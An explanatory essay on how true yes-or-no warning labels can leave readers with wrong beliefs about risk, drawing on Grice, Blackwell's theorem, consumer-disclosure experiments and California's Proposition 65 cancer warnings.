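# When true but coarse warnings mislead: labels on food, drugs, privacy and AI

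## What is a coarse warning, and what would it mean for a true one to mislead?

Warning labels are short notices meant to alert people to a danger before they encounter it. They appear on products, medicines, websites and, more recently, the output of AI systems. Many amount to a yes or a no: this product can cause cancer, this drug has a serious side effect, an AI made this picture. But the dangers mostly come in degrees, so a label could be true in every word and still leave people with less accurate beliefs than if there had been no label.

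Suppose a wood varnish causes cancer in one of every 100 people who use it for most of their lives, and a herbal tea causes cancer in one of every 100,000 regular drinkers. Both carry the label "This product can cause cancer." Both warnings are true, but the cancer risk from the varnish is a thousand times higher, and shoppers can't tell that from the labels.

Cancer from these products is a *graded risk*, meaning that its size varies from case to case, so it is more useful for a shopper to know how large the risk is than whether it exists. A *coarse warning* is a true warning with fewer categories than the risk has meaningful levels. A difference in level is meaningful if it would change what a sensible person does. The coarsest kind is the yes-or-no, or binary, label. The level of risk at which "yes" begins is the *threshold*. If the regulator in the example sets it at one in a million,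 a hand soap with a risk of one in ten million carries no label, and shoppers may draw their own conclusions from the missing label, which is an *inference from silence*. A *uniform warning* has no threshold, because every item carries it whatever its risk.

| Product | Added lifetime risk | Yes-or-no label, threshold 1 in 1,000,000 | Uniform warning | Three-level label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varnish | 1 in 100 | Warning | Warning | High |
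| Tea | 1 in 100,000 | Warning | Warning | Low |
| Soap | 1 in 10,000,000 | No warning | Warning | Minimal |

Even the three-level label is coarse if the shop also sells a varnish with a risk of 1 in 1,000 and labels it "high", like the first varnish.

### From true words to false beliefs

Whether a warning is true, how much a reader can learn from it, and what the reader believes afterwards are three separate questions. The label on the tea is true. A shopper who knows the threshold can learn from it only that the risk is above one in a million. We can't tell from the label what she actually believes after reading it.

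*Taking Information Seriously* (Craswell 2006), a study of misrepresentation and non-disclosure in contract and consumer law, argues that legal scholars often fail to distinguish these properties. One statement can give accurate information about one matter and prompt a wrong conclusion about another, and there may be no way to remove the misleading part and keep the accurate part. From the tea label, a shopper correctly learns that the tea is not perfectly harmless, but may well also get a wildly wrong idea of how harmful it is. The view Craswell criticizes leaves out such cases because it treats information as single bits, each of which a seller can only disclose accurately, disclose inaccurately or keep quiet about.

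The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how a true statement can mislead. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it. In one of his examples, which Craswell retells, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by remarks that there is a petrol station three blocks away. If the passer-by knows that the station closed last year, the remark is still true, but it falsely implies that the driver can buy petrol there.

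The driver gets from the true sentence to the false belief by assuming that the passer-by is trying to help. Grice described how helpful speakers behave in a set of maxims, two of which explain the driver's inference. One is "Be relevant." A closed station is no use to a stranded driver, so a person who mentions a station presumably thinks it is open. Under the other, a maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires. The driver would need to know if the station had closed, so the driver takes the passer-by's silence to mean that it hasn't.

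A shopper who sees a cancer warning on tea can reason the same way, assuming that the danger must be worth knowing about and that someone would have mentioned it if the risk were only one in 100,000. Grice noted that hearers may suppose superfluous information was given for a particular reason. The result is a *false inference*, a wrong conclusion drawn from a true statement. For example, a reader of the American notice that smokeless tobacco is not a safe alternative to cigarettes may take "not safe" to mean "no safer".

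It is unclear how far this carries over from conversation to packaging. A shopper who knows that the law requires the same words on thousands of products has good reason to conclude very little from them. Not every omission is informative, either. Craswell points out that the passer-by also left out the brand and price of the petrol, and no driver would conclude that the passer-by did not know them, because people also value brevity. So one reader might infer a lot from a missing figure and another might infer nothing. The tea label misleads because the rule requires it for any risk above one in a million, while the shopper assumes it is required only for a risk worth worrying about.

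A true warning can mislead without anyone intending it to. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, reserve the word "deception" for cases in which somebody means to produce the false belief. They call it "paltering" when the deception uses a true statement, as when a car seller, asked about mechanical problems in the past year, answers that the car drives very smoothly. The regulator behind the tea label doesn't intend to deceive, but the shopper's belief is just as false. Brown and de Barra also discuss the World Health Organization's (WHO) statement in April 2020 that there was "currently no evidence" that people with antibodies to COVID-19 were safe from a second infection. A reader could take this to mean that scientists had looked for protection and found none, or that they had not looked yet.

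### Hazard and risk, relative and absolute

Some labels are coarse because the question behind them was coarse. The best-known list of causes of cancer comes from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO. IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. By these definitions, the varnish and the tea are equally hazards, and the thousandfold difference between them is a difference in risk. IARC identifies hazards even where the risks appear low, because many people may be exposed to small amounts of a substance and because exposure levels in many populations are unknown. In 2019 the agency changed the title of its series of reviews to match, from "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

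Processed meat shows how easily readers can mistake a hazard finding for a measure of risk. IARC places it in Group 1, together with tobacco smoking and asbestos (The Nutrition Source, Harvard, *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*). The groups rank the strength of the evidence. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains that Group 1 means convincing evidence that something causes cancer in humans, while Group 2A, which includes red meat, means evidence that is not definitive. Neither group measures how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure, so a Group 1 agent need not be more carcinogenic than one in the lower Group 2B (Science Media Centre Spain, *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO*). A person who sees ham in the same group as asbestos and decides that they are equally dangerous has drawn a false inference from a correct list.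 IARC leaves estimating the size of risks to other bodies, which is a reasonable division of labour, but problems start when a hazard finding goes straight onto a packet.

A warning can also contain a number and still leave out the size of the risk. In 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills raised the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel, by 100%. According to *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009), one in every 7,000 women on the previous generation of pills had a thrombosis, compared with two in every 7,000 on the new one. The *relative risk*, the ratio between the two risks, was (2/7,000) ÷ (1/7,000) = 2, a doubling. The *absolute risk*, the chance itself, rose by 2/7,000 − 1/7,000 = 1/7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points. Both 100% and 1 in 7,000 correctly describe the increase.

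The same ratio can describe large or small risks. The FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023), written for drug companies, gives the example of a medicine that lowers the risk of stroke from 2% to 1%. An advertiser may describe that as a 50% reduction, and the FDA recommends printing the two percentages next to it with equal prominence. A fall from 0.02% to 0.01% would also be a 50% reduction. Similarly, suppose the invented varnish raises the risk of a common cancer from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, and the invented tea raises the risk of a rare one from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. "Doubles your risk" would then be true on both packets, and as coarse as the original label.

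Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* that people given only a relative risk will probably assume a starting risk from their own experience, so their impressions will vary with what they know. Even readers who assume the right starting risk can misread the increase. A 50% increase on a risk of 10% makes 15%, but a reader could take it to mean 60%.

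### Four yardsticks

To test whether a label misleads more than it informs, we need to compare people who have the label with people who do not. Comparing it with a more detailed label is a harder test, and a label can pass one test and fail the other. We also need to choose a measure, and there are at least four options, which do not always agree.

The most direct measure is the average error in beliefs, which is the size of the gap between the risk each person believes in and the true risk, averaged over people and products. Whether a label shrinks that average depends on the threshold, the spread of the risks and what people thought beforehand. The scale also matters. A shopper who puts the risk of the tea at 1 in 100 and a shopper who thinks the varnish harmless are both wrong by about one percentage point, although the first only misses a pleasant drink and the second runs a 1 in 100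 risk of cancer. Measured as a ratio, the first shopper's belief is a thousand times too high. Each person's error should be calculated before averaging, because if as many people guess too high as too low, the typical guess can be right while almost everybody is wrong. Farmer and colleagues therefore examine the typical estimate and the size of individual errors separately.

Another test is whether people can rank the items correctly. Craswell's example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's mileage ratings for cars. By 1984 these overstated real mileage by 10% in the city and 22% on the highway, and the agency cut them accordingly. The old ratings had misinformed buyers who were budgeting for fuel, but buyers could still use them to compare cars, provided that the ratings were inflated evenly.

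Craswell writes *x* for the true value of an attribute and *p(x)* for the value that consumers perceive. If *p(x) = x*, they have the level right, and if the slope *p′(x) = 1*, they would correctly perceive a change. For a reader who relies only on a yes-or-no label, *p* is flat except for one jump at the threshold. If a varnish maker cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and the label stays the same, such a reader perceives no improvement.

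Helping people judge the level of a risk can conflict with helping them rank products by it. At various times the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, stopped cigarette companies from advertising that their brands were lower in tar or nicotine, for fear that smokers would underestimate the danger of smoking in general. Craswell objects that the ban took away information about differences between brands, and that competition to lower tar resumed only when the Commission relented. Smokers could make up much of the difference by drawing harder on a low-tar cigarette, which weakens the objection in this case, but the two goals still conflict.

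Another test is whether people act as they would if they knew the size of the risk. People can pass this test even when their beliefs are wrong. Someone who thinks the varnish kills one user in three will open a window and wear a mask, and someone who knows the true figure may do the same.

A warning can also affect outcomes, meaning the illnesses, costs and losses that follow. Many women stopped taking the pill after the 1995 warning, and Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year, at a cost to the National Health Service of about £4–6 million. Pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis more than the pill does, so women who stopped taking the pill to avoid thrombosis could increase their risk if they became pregnant. Gigerenzer believes that absolute figures would have avoided the panic, which is plausible but can't be tested directly.

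Accurate beliefs do not guarantee good outcomes either. Craswell borrows the economist George Akerlof's model of a market where buyers know the average quality of the goods but cannot tell one seller from another. No seller gains by offering better goods than the rest, so quality falls until everyone sells the worst. Buyers are then right about every product on sale, but they have only the worst goods to choose from.

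### Why truth and good design do not settle the matter

Checking that a warning is accurate, printed as the rules require, legible and noticed doesn't show what people believe afterwards. American advertising law now takes some account of those beliefs. Kraft once advertised that its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk each, while imitation slices used hardly any. Both statements were true. The FTC still held Kraft liable because the advertisement implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more than an imitation slice. In fact, processing destroys some of the milk's calcium, and the imitations got calcium from other sources.

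Judges and commissioners used to settle such cases by looking at the advertisement themselves. Now they often rely on tests in which a sample of consumers see the advertisement and report what they take it to mean. Sometimes another group sees an improved version, and the difference between the groups roughly shows how much of the deception the advertiser could have avoided. The share of consumers who must be misled for an advertisement to be illegal is lower where the mistake could cause serious injury.

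The same kind of evidence can show whether a true warning misleads, but we also need a reasonable estimate of the real risk to compare people's beliefs with. That is easy for the varnish and the tea because their numbers are invented. For many of the hazards on IARC's list, nobody has such an estimate at the exposures most people encounter, so "can cause cancer" may be about as much as anyone can justify printing.

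## When does a true yes-or-no warning leave its reader worse off?

A shopper whose only information is the warning "can cause cancer" can still use it well if she knows which products carry it. A theorem from the early 1950s implies that a reader who knows the labelling rule cannot expect to make worse decisions because of the label. If a true label does leave people worse off, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false for them.

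### Blackwell's result

The theorem is by David Blackwell, a mathematician then at Howard University. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines an experiment as anything that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. A blood test is an experiment in this sense. So is a label, where the true state is the product's risk and the observation is either a warning or no warning. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if a person choosing an action can do at least as well on average with A as with B, whatever her options and possible losses.

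Nobody could check every possible decision, but there is a simpler test. A is more informative than B if someone with only A's results could produce B's from them by throwing away detail or adding random noise. The 1951 paper proved that passing this test is enough, but proved the converse only for a world with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proved the full equivalence, which two other mathematicians had by then established for experiments with finitely many outcomes.

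By this test, a label is at least as good as no label, because anyone can cover the label with a sticker. Intuitively, a reader can always ignore the label and do what she would have done without it. The exact risk figure is at least as good as the label, because anyone who knows it can work out whether the label applies.

The test can't rank every pair of labels. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls the ranking a partial order because one signal counts as more informative only if it is more useful for all decisions. Suppose one yes-or-no label has a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and another has a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000. Neither can replace the other, and which is better depends on what the shopper is trying to decide.

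The theorem assumes an ideal reader who knows how common each level of risk is and which products get the label. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, and then takes the best action given those beliefs. Reading the label takes her no time or effort. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) adds that her losses must not depend on the information itself, which rules out a warning that harms a patient by frightening her. The guarantee applies to her average result over all products, so a particular label may still lead her to a worse choice.

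### A thousand products

Of 1,000 hypothetical products, 700 carry no cancer risk, 250 carry a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, like the tea, and 50 carry a risk of 1 in 100, like the varnish. The regulator labels the 300 products that carry any risk. A perfect reader knows all these figures but can tell products apart only by the label.

Without labels, she has to give every product the average risk. The 50 dangerous products contribute 50 × 1% and the 250 low-risk products contribute 250 × 0.001%, for a total of 50.25%, or 0.05% per product across all 1,000. With labels, she divides the same total among the 300 labelled products, which gives 0.17% each, and she knows that the other 700 carry no risk.

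| Products | True risk | Belief without labels | Belief with labels | Error without labels (percentage points) | Error with labels (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 0.05% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.95 | 0.83 |

One way to score her is by mean squared error, the average of her squared errors over the 1,000 products. Guessing the average risk minimizes this score, so a perfect reader has no reason to guess anything else. Her score is 0.0475 without labels and 0.0416 with them, a fall of about 12%. The average size of her errors also falls by about 12%, from 0.095 to 0.083 percentage points. The theorem leads us to expect an improvement here, because QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* lists lower expected uncertainty, under any of a wide class of measures, as another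 way to define a more informative signal.

Yet her beliefs about the 250 trivial risks become less accurate. She used to think these products were 50 times as dangerous as they are, and the label raises that to about 168 times. A tea company has good reason to complain, even though the label helps its customers on average, because they gain more on the 50 dangerous products and the 700 harmless ones than they lose on trivial risks like tea.

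The improvement is only 12% because of where the regulator set the threshold, not because the label has only two categories. If the regulator labelled only the 50 dangerous products, a perfect reader would estimate the risk at 1% for labelled products and about 0.0003% for the rest, which would remove more than 99.99% of the squared error. That threshold would be better for most shoppers, but someone who wants to avoid even a risk of 1 in 100,000 would prefer the label on all 300.

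Many quantities are spread more evenly than these risks. Suppose that one follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, and that a label divides the items at the median into "high" and "low". The average of each half lies √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from the middle. A reader who interprets the label perfectly guesses the average of the half it names. Her guesses capture 2/π of the variance (the square of that distance), or about 64%. Three equal groups would capture about 79%. A label on only the top 5% of items would capture 22%, as would a label on all but the bottom 5%. The same warning on every item would capture none.

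But the theorem is about actions, so we need to add a decision to the example. Suppose that 1,000 shoppers each intend to use a different one of the products for life. Together they can expect about half a case of cancer, an average risk of 0.05% each. Suppose also that going without is as bad for each shopper as a 0.1% chance of cancer. Without labels, they all use their products, because 0.05% is less than 0.1%. With labels, the 300 who see a warning go without, because their average risk is about 0.17%. Their sacrifice is as bad as 0.3 cases of cancer but prevents about half a case, so the shoppers are better off overall. If going without were as bad as a 0.5% chance of cancer, shoppers who read the label correctly would all still use their products, and the label would do neither good nor harm.

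### Overreaction

A shopper might assume that any warning means a 1% risk, perhaps because she thinks regulators warn only about serious dangers. She would be exactly right about the 50 dangerous products and the 700 harmless ones, but she would overestimate the risk of the other 250 by almost a full percentage point. Her mean squared error would be 0.25, more than five times that of a reader with no label.

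How much can a reader overestimate the risk before she would do better without the label? If she takes a warning to mean a risk of *r* percent and no warning to mean zero risk, her mean squared error is 0.0416 + 0.3 × (*r* − 0.1675)². Here 0.0416 is a perfect reader's error, and 0.3 is the share of products with a label.

| Risk she reads into the warning | Her mean squared error, compared with no label |
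|---|---|
| 0.03% | About the same |
| 0.17% (correct) | 12% lower |
| 0.31% | About the same |
| 0.5% | 57% higher |
| 1% | 426% higher |

The warning stops helping her if she reads it as more than about 0.31%, which is less than twice the correct reading. She can underestimate by much more, down to a sixth of the correct reading, before she loses the benefit.

Let *W* be the perfect reader's mean squared error and *G* the amount by which the label reduces it. As a rough rule, someone who moves her beliefs *k* times as far as the label justifies, for labelled and unlabelled items alike, has an error of *W* + (*k* − 1)²*G*, compared with *W* + *G* if there were no label. The label therefore reduces her error as long as *k* is between 0 and 2. In the median split, she can read "high" as up to 1.6 standard deviations above the middle, when the right figure is 0.8, and still do better than with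 no label. The shopper who reads every warning as 1% has moved about eight times as far as the label justifies.

Her mistake doesn't always harm her. If going without the product is as bad as a 0.1% chance of cancer, she avoids the 300 labelled products, as the perfect reader does. If it is as bad as a 0.5% chance, she still avoids them, but she shouldn't. If 300 shoppers do the same, their combined sacrifice is as bad as 1.5 cases of cancer, three times the half a case that they and the other shoppers would have risked with no labels. Her reading does harm whenever going without is as bad as a chance of cancer between 0.17% and 1%.

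*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that a reader who overreacts to information can do worse with some information than with none, even when she has only two actions to choose from, because she is too eager to give up what she would otherwise have done. Among the updating rules the paper studies, only Bayes' rule guarantees both that more information never hurts and that strictly more information always helps with at least one decision.

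A true label can also hurt a reader who understands it correctly but acts on it badly. Suppose a shopper correctly estimates that labelled products carry a 0.17% risk on average. Her rule is to avoid anything above 0.1%, even though going without a product is as bad for her as a 0.5% risk. Without labels, she would estimate a 0.05% risk for every product and use them all, which is the best she could do. With labels, she avoids the 300 labelled products, although using them would be better for her on average. Exact figures would have led her to the right choices, because every true risk is either far below 0.1% or well above 0.5%. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* gives the mathematical condition under which better information can hurt in this way. It also shows that when many people with different faulty rules may use the information, their mistakes can sometimes average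 out, so that more information does no harm overall.

### Guessing why the label is there

Shoppers seldom know the labelling rule, so they have to guess why a label is there. Bar-Gill, Schkade and Sunstein (2019) modelled this guess and then tested it in *Drawing False Inferences from Mandated Disclosures*. In the model, a consumer starts with some probability, *p₀*, that an ingredient is harmful, then learns that the government requires a label for it. She thinks there is a probability *q* that the government would require a label only if it believed the ingredient harmful. Otherwise, she thinks, it would require one regardless of harm, because people have a right to know what they eat or because a lobby pressed for it. The larger *q* is, and the more she trusts the government's evidence, the more the label should raise her estimate of harm. If *q* is zero, the label should not change her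 estimate.

The consumer's estimate depends heavily on *q*. Suppose *p₀* is 20% and the government's evidence is right nine times in ten. If the consumer is sure that the government acts only on harm, she expects a label on 90% of harmful ingredients and 10% of harmless ones. Her new estimate is (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 69%. If *q* is one half, the same calculation gives about 30%. So if the government labels an ingredient because of a right to know, a consumer who is certain that it acted on harm raises her estimate from 20% to 69% without any evidence.

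For the test, Bar-Gill and colleagues recruited 1,675 American adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They asked some about genetically modified (GM) ingredients and others about "Z25", a preservative they had made up. Participants read either that the government had left the matter to food producers, that it had required a statement that the food contains the ingredient, or that it had required a warning of at least some risk for some people. Some participants were also told the government's motive, which was new research, a right to know or political pressure. Others picked the motive they thought most likely. All of them then rated how likely the ingredient was to cause harm, from 0 (definitely won't) to 100 (definitely will).

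People who believed that new research lay behind a label or warning reasonably rated the ingredient as riskier than people who learned that the government had done nothing. People who believed that political pressure lay behind it did not raise their ratings, and for GM ingredients they lowered them slightly. Oddly, believing that the motive was a right to know raised ratings for Z25 as much as believing in new research did, although that motive, taken at face value, gives no information about harm. The researchers suspect that people think the government invokes a right to know only when there is something worth knowing, which in Grice's terms means that readers assumed the label was relevant.

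The American rule on GM labels did not rest on new evidence of harm. Of the participants who had to pick a motive for it, 16% chose new research and 38% chose a right to know, so the paper estimates that up to 54% of consumers could draw a false inference. For plain disclosures, which are what the law requires, 16% is the safer estimate. Among people who attributed a GM rule to a right to know, estimates of harm rose after a warning but did not change significantly after a plain disclosure. After a disclosure, they looked more worried than the no-action group partly because that group had become less worried. Participants also rated whether the ingredient would cause harm, not how much, so the study can't show how far their estimates were from the size of the risk.

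The labels had the most effect on people who were unsure. Among the 8.6% of respondents who started out completely certain that the ingredient was safe or completely certain that it was harmful, only 13.1% changed their rating after a label or warning, compared with 67.7% of everyone else. This fits the model, and it means that the people who could learn the most from a label are also the ones it can mislead the most.

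Bar-Gill and colleagues consider adding a corrective line to the label, such as a statement that the best scientific evidence suggests GM foods carry no health risks. They doubt that companies would always do this voluntarily, because a seller who pays to reassure the public also reassures its rivals' customers, and because a sentence that mentions both "GM food" and "hazardous" might alarm people even if it denies the connection. They also acknowledge that some shoppers object to genetic modification on moral grounds. The label can help these shoppers without misleading them about health.

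### A disclaimer that counted against the better dentist

A required notice can also mislead readers about something other than danger. Florida allows any licensed dentist to fit implants, though few have formal training in it. The American Academy of Implant Dentistry (AAID) gives credentials to dentists with substantial training and experience. The state required anyone who advertised these credentials to add a disclaimer that neither the American Dental Association nor the state dental board recognized implant dentistry as a specialty or the AAID as a "bona fide specialty accrediting organization."

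Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, tested this disclaimer for a court case about the rule. Interviewers who did not know the study's purpose approached people in shopping malls in three Florida cities, and 317 took part. Each saw two mock advertisements and said which dentist they would recommend to a friend who needed an implant. "Dr Reed" listed AAID credentials, and "Dr Smith" listed no implant qualifications. Dr Reed's advertisement had no disclaimer, the state's disclaimer, or a milder one the researchers had written.

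Without a disclaimer, 13% of 112 people recommended Dr Smith. With the state's disclaimer, 21% of 100 people did, and with the milder version 15% of 105. The reason seems to be that some readers wrongly inferred that the AAID wasn't genuine because it wasn't recognized as a specialty body. Of the people who saw the state's disclaimer, 48% agreed that the AAID was not a bona fide credentialing organization, compared with 36% of those who didn't see it. Inattention doesn't explain this, because people who kept the advertisement in front of them while answering were more likely to agree than those who had handed it back (57% against 39%).

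Florida required the disclaimer only from dentists who advertised the credentials, so a reader who knew the rule would have drawn the opposite conclusion and taken the disclaimer as a sign of extra training. Dr Smith's advertisement had no disclaimer because he didn't have the credentials.

The evidence on choices is weaker than the paper suggests. Green and Armstrong report no significance test. Under a standard test, a gap at least as large as the one between 13% and 21% would appear in roughly 10% to 14% of such experiments even if the disclaimer had no effect. The results by education and sex, including a rise from 13% to 28% among women, come from even smaller groups. The choice was also hypothetical, and Dr Smith was less qualified only by credentials.

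One paper argues that a proper cost-benefit test would probably end mandatory disclaimers altogether. It reviews 18 earlier experiments and concludes that such messages caused confusion in every one. But in one of these, a notice that two drug companies with similar names were unconnected cut wrong answers among 600 doctors and pharmacists from 58% to 46%. The paper also cites a pooled analysis of 79 comparisons in which product warnings raised safe behaviour by 15.7% on average, though in a third of the comparisons the warning had no effect or made behaviour less safe. These mixed results make it hard to justify abolishing mandatory disclaimers in general.

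One of the paper's cases shows a limit of the theorem, which covers how well a reader achieves her own goals but not the effects on anyone else. When the US National Park Service put up a sign to discourage the theft of petrified wood, the theft rate was 7.92%, compared with just under 3% without the sign. The proposed explanation is that visitors learned from the sign how common theft was. They were probably right about that, and those who acted on it presumably got what they wanted.

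### Reading the blank space

Dr Smith's advertisement also raises the question of what readers conclude when there is no notice. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5 and may choose whether to post them. If customers assume that a restaurant without a posted grade is average, a 3, then those with a 4 or a 5 will post. The rest have grades of 1, 2 or 3, and average 2. Once customers realize this, the 3s have a reason to post, and then the 2s. In the end only the 1s don't post, so customers know every grade even though no law requires posting.

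Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this reasoning in laboratory experiments using a simple game, in which a sender had private information and a receiver acted on whatever the sender chose to reveal. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Receivers' actions were consistent with their stated beliefs, so their mistake was in what they inferred from silence. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence.

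When a warning is required, its absence indicates lower risk, so a reader who draws no conclusion from a missing warning will overestimate the risk of unlabelled products. Suppose she reads the warning correctly but still believes that the 700 unlabelled products among the 1,000 carry a 0.05% risk. Her mean squared error then falls by about 9% instead of 12%, so she is still better off with the label.

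Concluding too much from a missing label can be worse. Suppose that the regulator has tested only half of the risky products, so 25 of the dangerous ones and 125 of the trivial ones carry no label, and that going without a product is as bad as a 0.02% chance of cancer. With no labels, all 1,000 shoppers would go without, since the average risk is 0.05%, and their sacrifice would be as bad as 0.2 cases of cancer. With labels, they assume that unlabelled products carry no risk. The 850 with unlabelled products use them and can expect about 0.25 cases, and the other 150 go without, which is as bad as another 0.03. The total is 0.28, about 40% worse than with no labels. A perfect reader would know that the unlabelled products still carry an average risk of 0.03%, and would avoid them too. The same may be true of pictures. People who see "AI-generated" on some may trust the unlabelled ones more,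 which researchers call an implied authenticity effect.

### When warnings crowd out other information

All these readers made some mistake. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue in *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities*, later published as *Misprioritized Information*, that true information can harm even buyers who make none. Their buyers are rational, know that sellers are trying to influence them, and draw the right conclusions from what they haven't read. But reading takes effort, so they read only part of the information, and whoever decides what comes first largely decides what they read. This argument drops the theorem's assumption that taking in information takes no effort.

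The theorem compares a signal with one that contains less information. If a buyer will read only one more line, a prominent warning replaces something else she would have read. The old and new signals may then each contain information the other lacks, so the theorem no longer guarantees that she gains.

Whether a warning helps its reader depends on the product. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar loosely call a product's features complements when one bad feature spoils the whole. A shabby room or bad food can ruin a resort holiday however good the pool is, so buyers most need to hear about the bad features, while sellers would rather talk about the good ones. A rule that puts warnings first helps these buyers. When the features are substitutes, one good feature is enough. A day at a theme park can be a success even if some rides are dull. Sellers and buyers then both want the good features to come first,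 so a compulsory warning hinders them.

Suppose a theme park has two rides, each equally likely to be good or dull. A day there is worth £10 to a visitor if at least one ride is good and nothing otherwise, and a ticket costs £8. Visitors read only one line about the park. If the owner chooses the line, it will name a good ride whenever there is one, so visitors buy exactly when they should. If the law instead requires the line to name a dull ride whenever there is one, three quarters of parks will carry a warning. A visitor who reads it can work out that the other ride has a two-in-three chance of being good. The day is then worth £6.67 to her on average, less than the ticket price, so she stays at home. Half of all parks have one good ride and one dull one, and she misses all of them even though she reasoned correctly from the warning.

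If a day were worth £10 only when both rides were good, the results would be reversed. The warning would sort the parks perfectly, and a line chosen by the owner would leave visitors unsure. In the paper's general analysis, warnings are also more valuable on expensive products, where buyers are more likely to regret a purchase. With cheap products, buyers mainly regret missing something good.

Putting everything on the label doesn't solve the problem. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) write that full disclosure with no order of priority is never optimal in their model, because it never directs buyers to the features they care about most. In the theorem, the exact figure beats the coarse label only for a reader who takes in all of it. Readers also become less attentive to a warning they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. In some economic theories,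 coarse grades work best even for readers who miss nothing.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't test how often real warnings displace something more useful. A serious cancer risk probably belongs with the complements, since few good features make up for it, so the argument gives little reason to object to the label on the varnish. The 250 trivial warnings are more doubtful. The paper advises regulators to make sure that the information they add matters more to buyers than what it replaces. A notice about a 1 in 100,000 risk could easily fail that test if it keeps people from reading that the product is flammable.

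## What have yes-or-no labels on food and household products done to beliefs about risk?

California, which has required cancer warnings on ordinary goods since the late 1980s, is the closest real case to the shop that sells varnish and tea. Its voters passed Proposition 65 in November 1986, by 63% to 37%. The law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that can cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. Newser's *California Warning Labels Have Become a Joke. But They Work* mentions warnings on baked goods and faux leather jackets, and at Disneyland. People in other states see the warnings too, because many companies print one label for the whole country, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Warning Labels Based on California's Proposition 65*.

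### How a product comes to carry the warning

Proposition 65 warnings start from a list of chemicals kept by California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA). The list had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. The 2025 ruling in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, describes three ways a chemical can get onto the list: the state's experts conclude that valid tests clearly show it causes cancer; one of five outside bodies, including IARC and the FDA, identifies it as a cause; or a state or federal agency requires a label that identifies it as one. Tests on animals are enough. In IARC's terms this is a list of hazards, so a chemical's presence on it doesn't show what dose people get from a chair or a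 biscuit.

Dose matters at the second step. A business doesn't have to warn if its product exposes people to so little of a chemical that a lifetime of such exposure is calculated to cause cancer in no more than one in 100,000 people. This limit equals the risk from the invented herbal tea. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, spreads it over 70 years and gets about 1 in 7 million a year. For some chemicals, OEHHA publishes the daily amount that corresponds to this risk, and a business can also hire its own experts to argue for a different amount.

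If companies warned only above this level, a reader who knew the rule would find the label useful. But if a company leaves off the warning and is sued, the law requires it to prove that exposure is below the level, while a private plaintiff need only credibly allege that the product contains some of the chemical. Anyone acting in the public interest can sue after giving 60 days' notice, if no public prosecutor has taken up the case. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and a successful private plaintiff receives a quarter of it plus reasonable legal fees. One violation that lasted a year could in principle cost more than $900,000.

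By 2020 private enforcers had filed more than 30,000 notices, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020), and 829 settlements in 2018 came to $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Printing a warning costs very little by comparison, and the penalties apply only to missing warnings. The law firm Steptoe, a critic of the law, writes that many companies add warnings only to reduce the risk of litigation. OEHHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that reading glasses and jewellery generally don't expose people to enough nickel to require a warning, though some carry one. It also says that the office usually doesn't know why a company has decided to warn.

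Unneeded warnings make a label less informative, even for a perfect reader. Among the 1,000 products in the last section, labelling the 300 risky ones cut her mean squared error in estimating risk by about 12%. If the makers of half the 700 harmless products also print the Proposition 65 warning to avoid lawsuits, 650 products carry it. The average risk of the labelled products then falls from 0.17% to 0.08%, and the label cuts her error by only about 3%. If every company prints the warning, she learns nothing from it.

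A missing warning is also hard to interpret. A jar of salsa may have no warning because it doesn't contain the chemical, because the dose is tiny, or because the law exempts its maker for having fewer than ten employees.

### Coffee, chips and the word "known"

Acrylamide went through all of these steps. OEHHA listed it in 1990, based on findings by IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency, when people knew it as an industrial chemical in plastics and grout. In 2002 researchers discovered that it also forms in potatoes, grain and coffee during frying, roasting and baking. OEHHA then considered exempting chemicals that form in cooking. It recognised that warnings might put people off foods they need for a balanced diet, and might cause "warning fatigue", its term for habituation, but it adopted no exemption.

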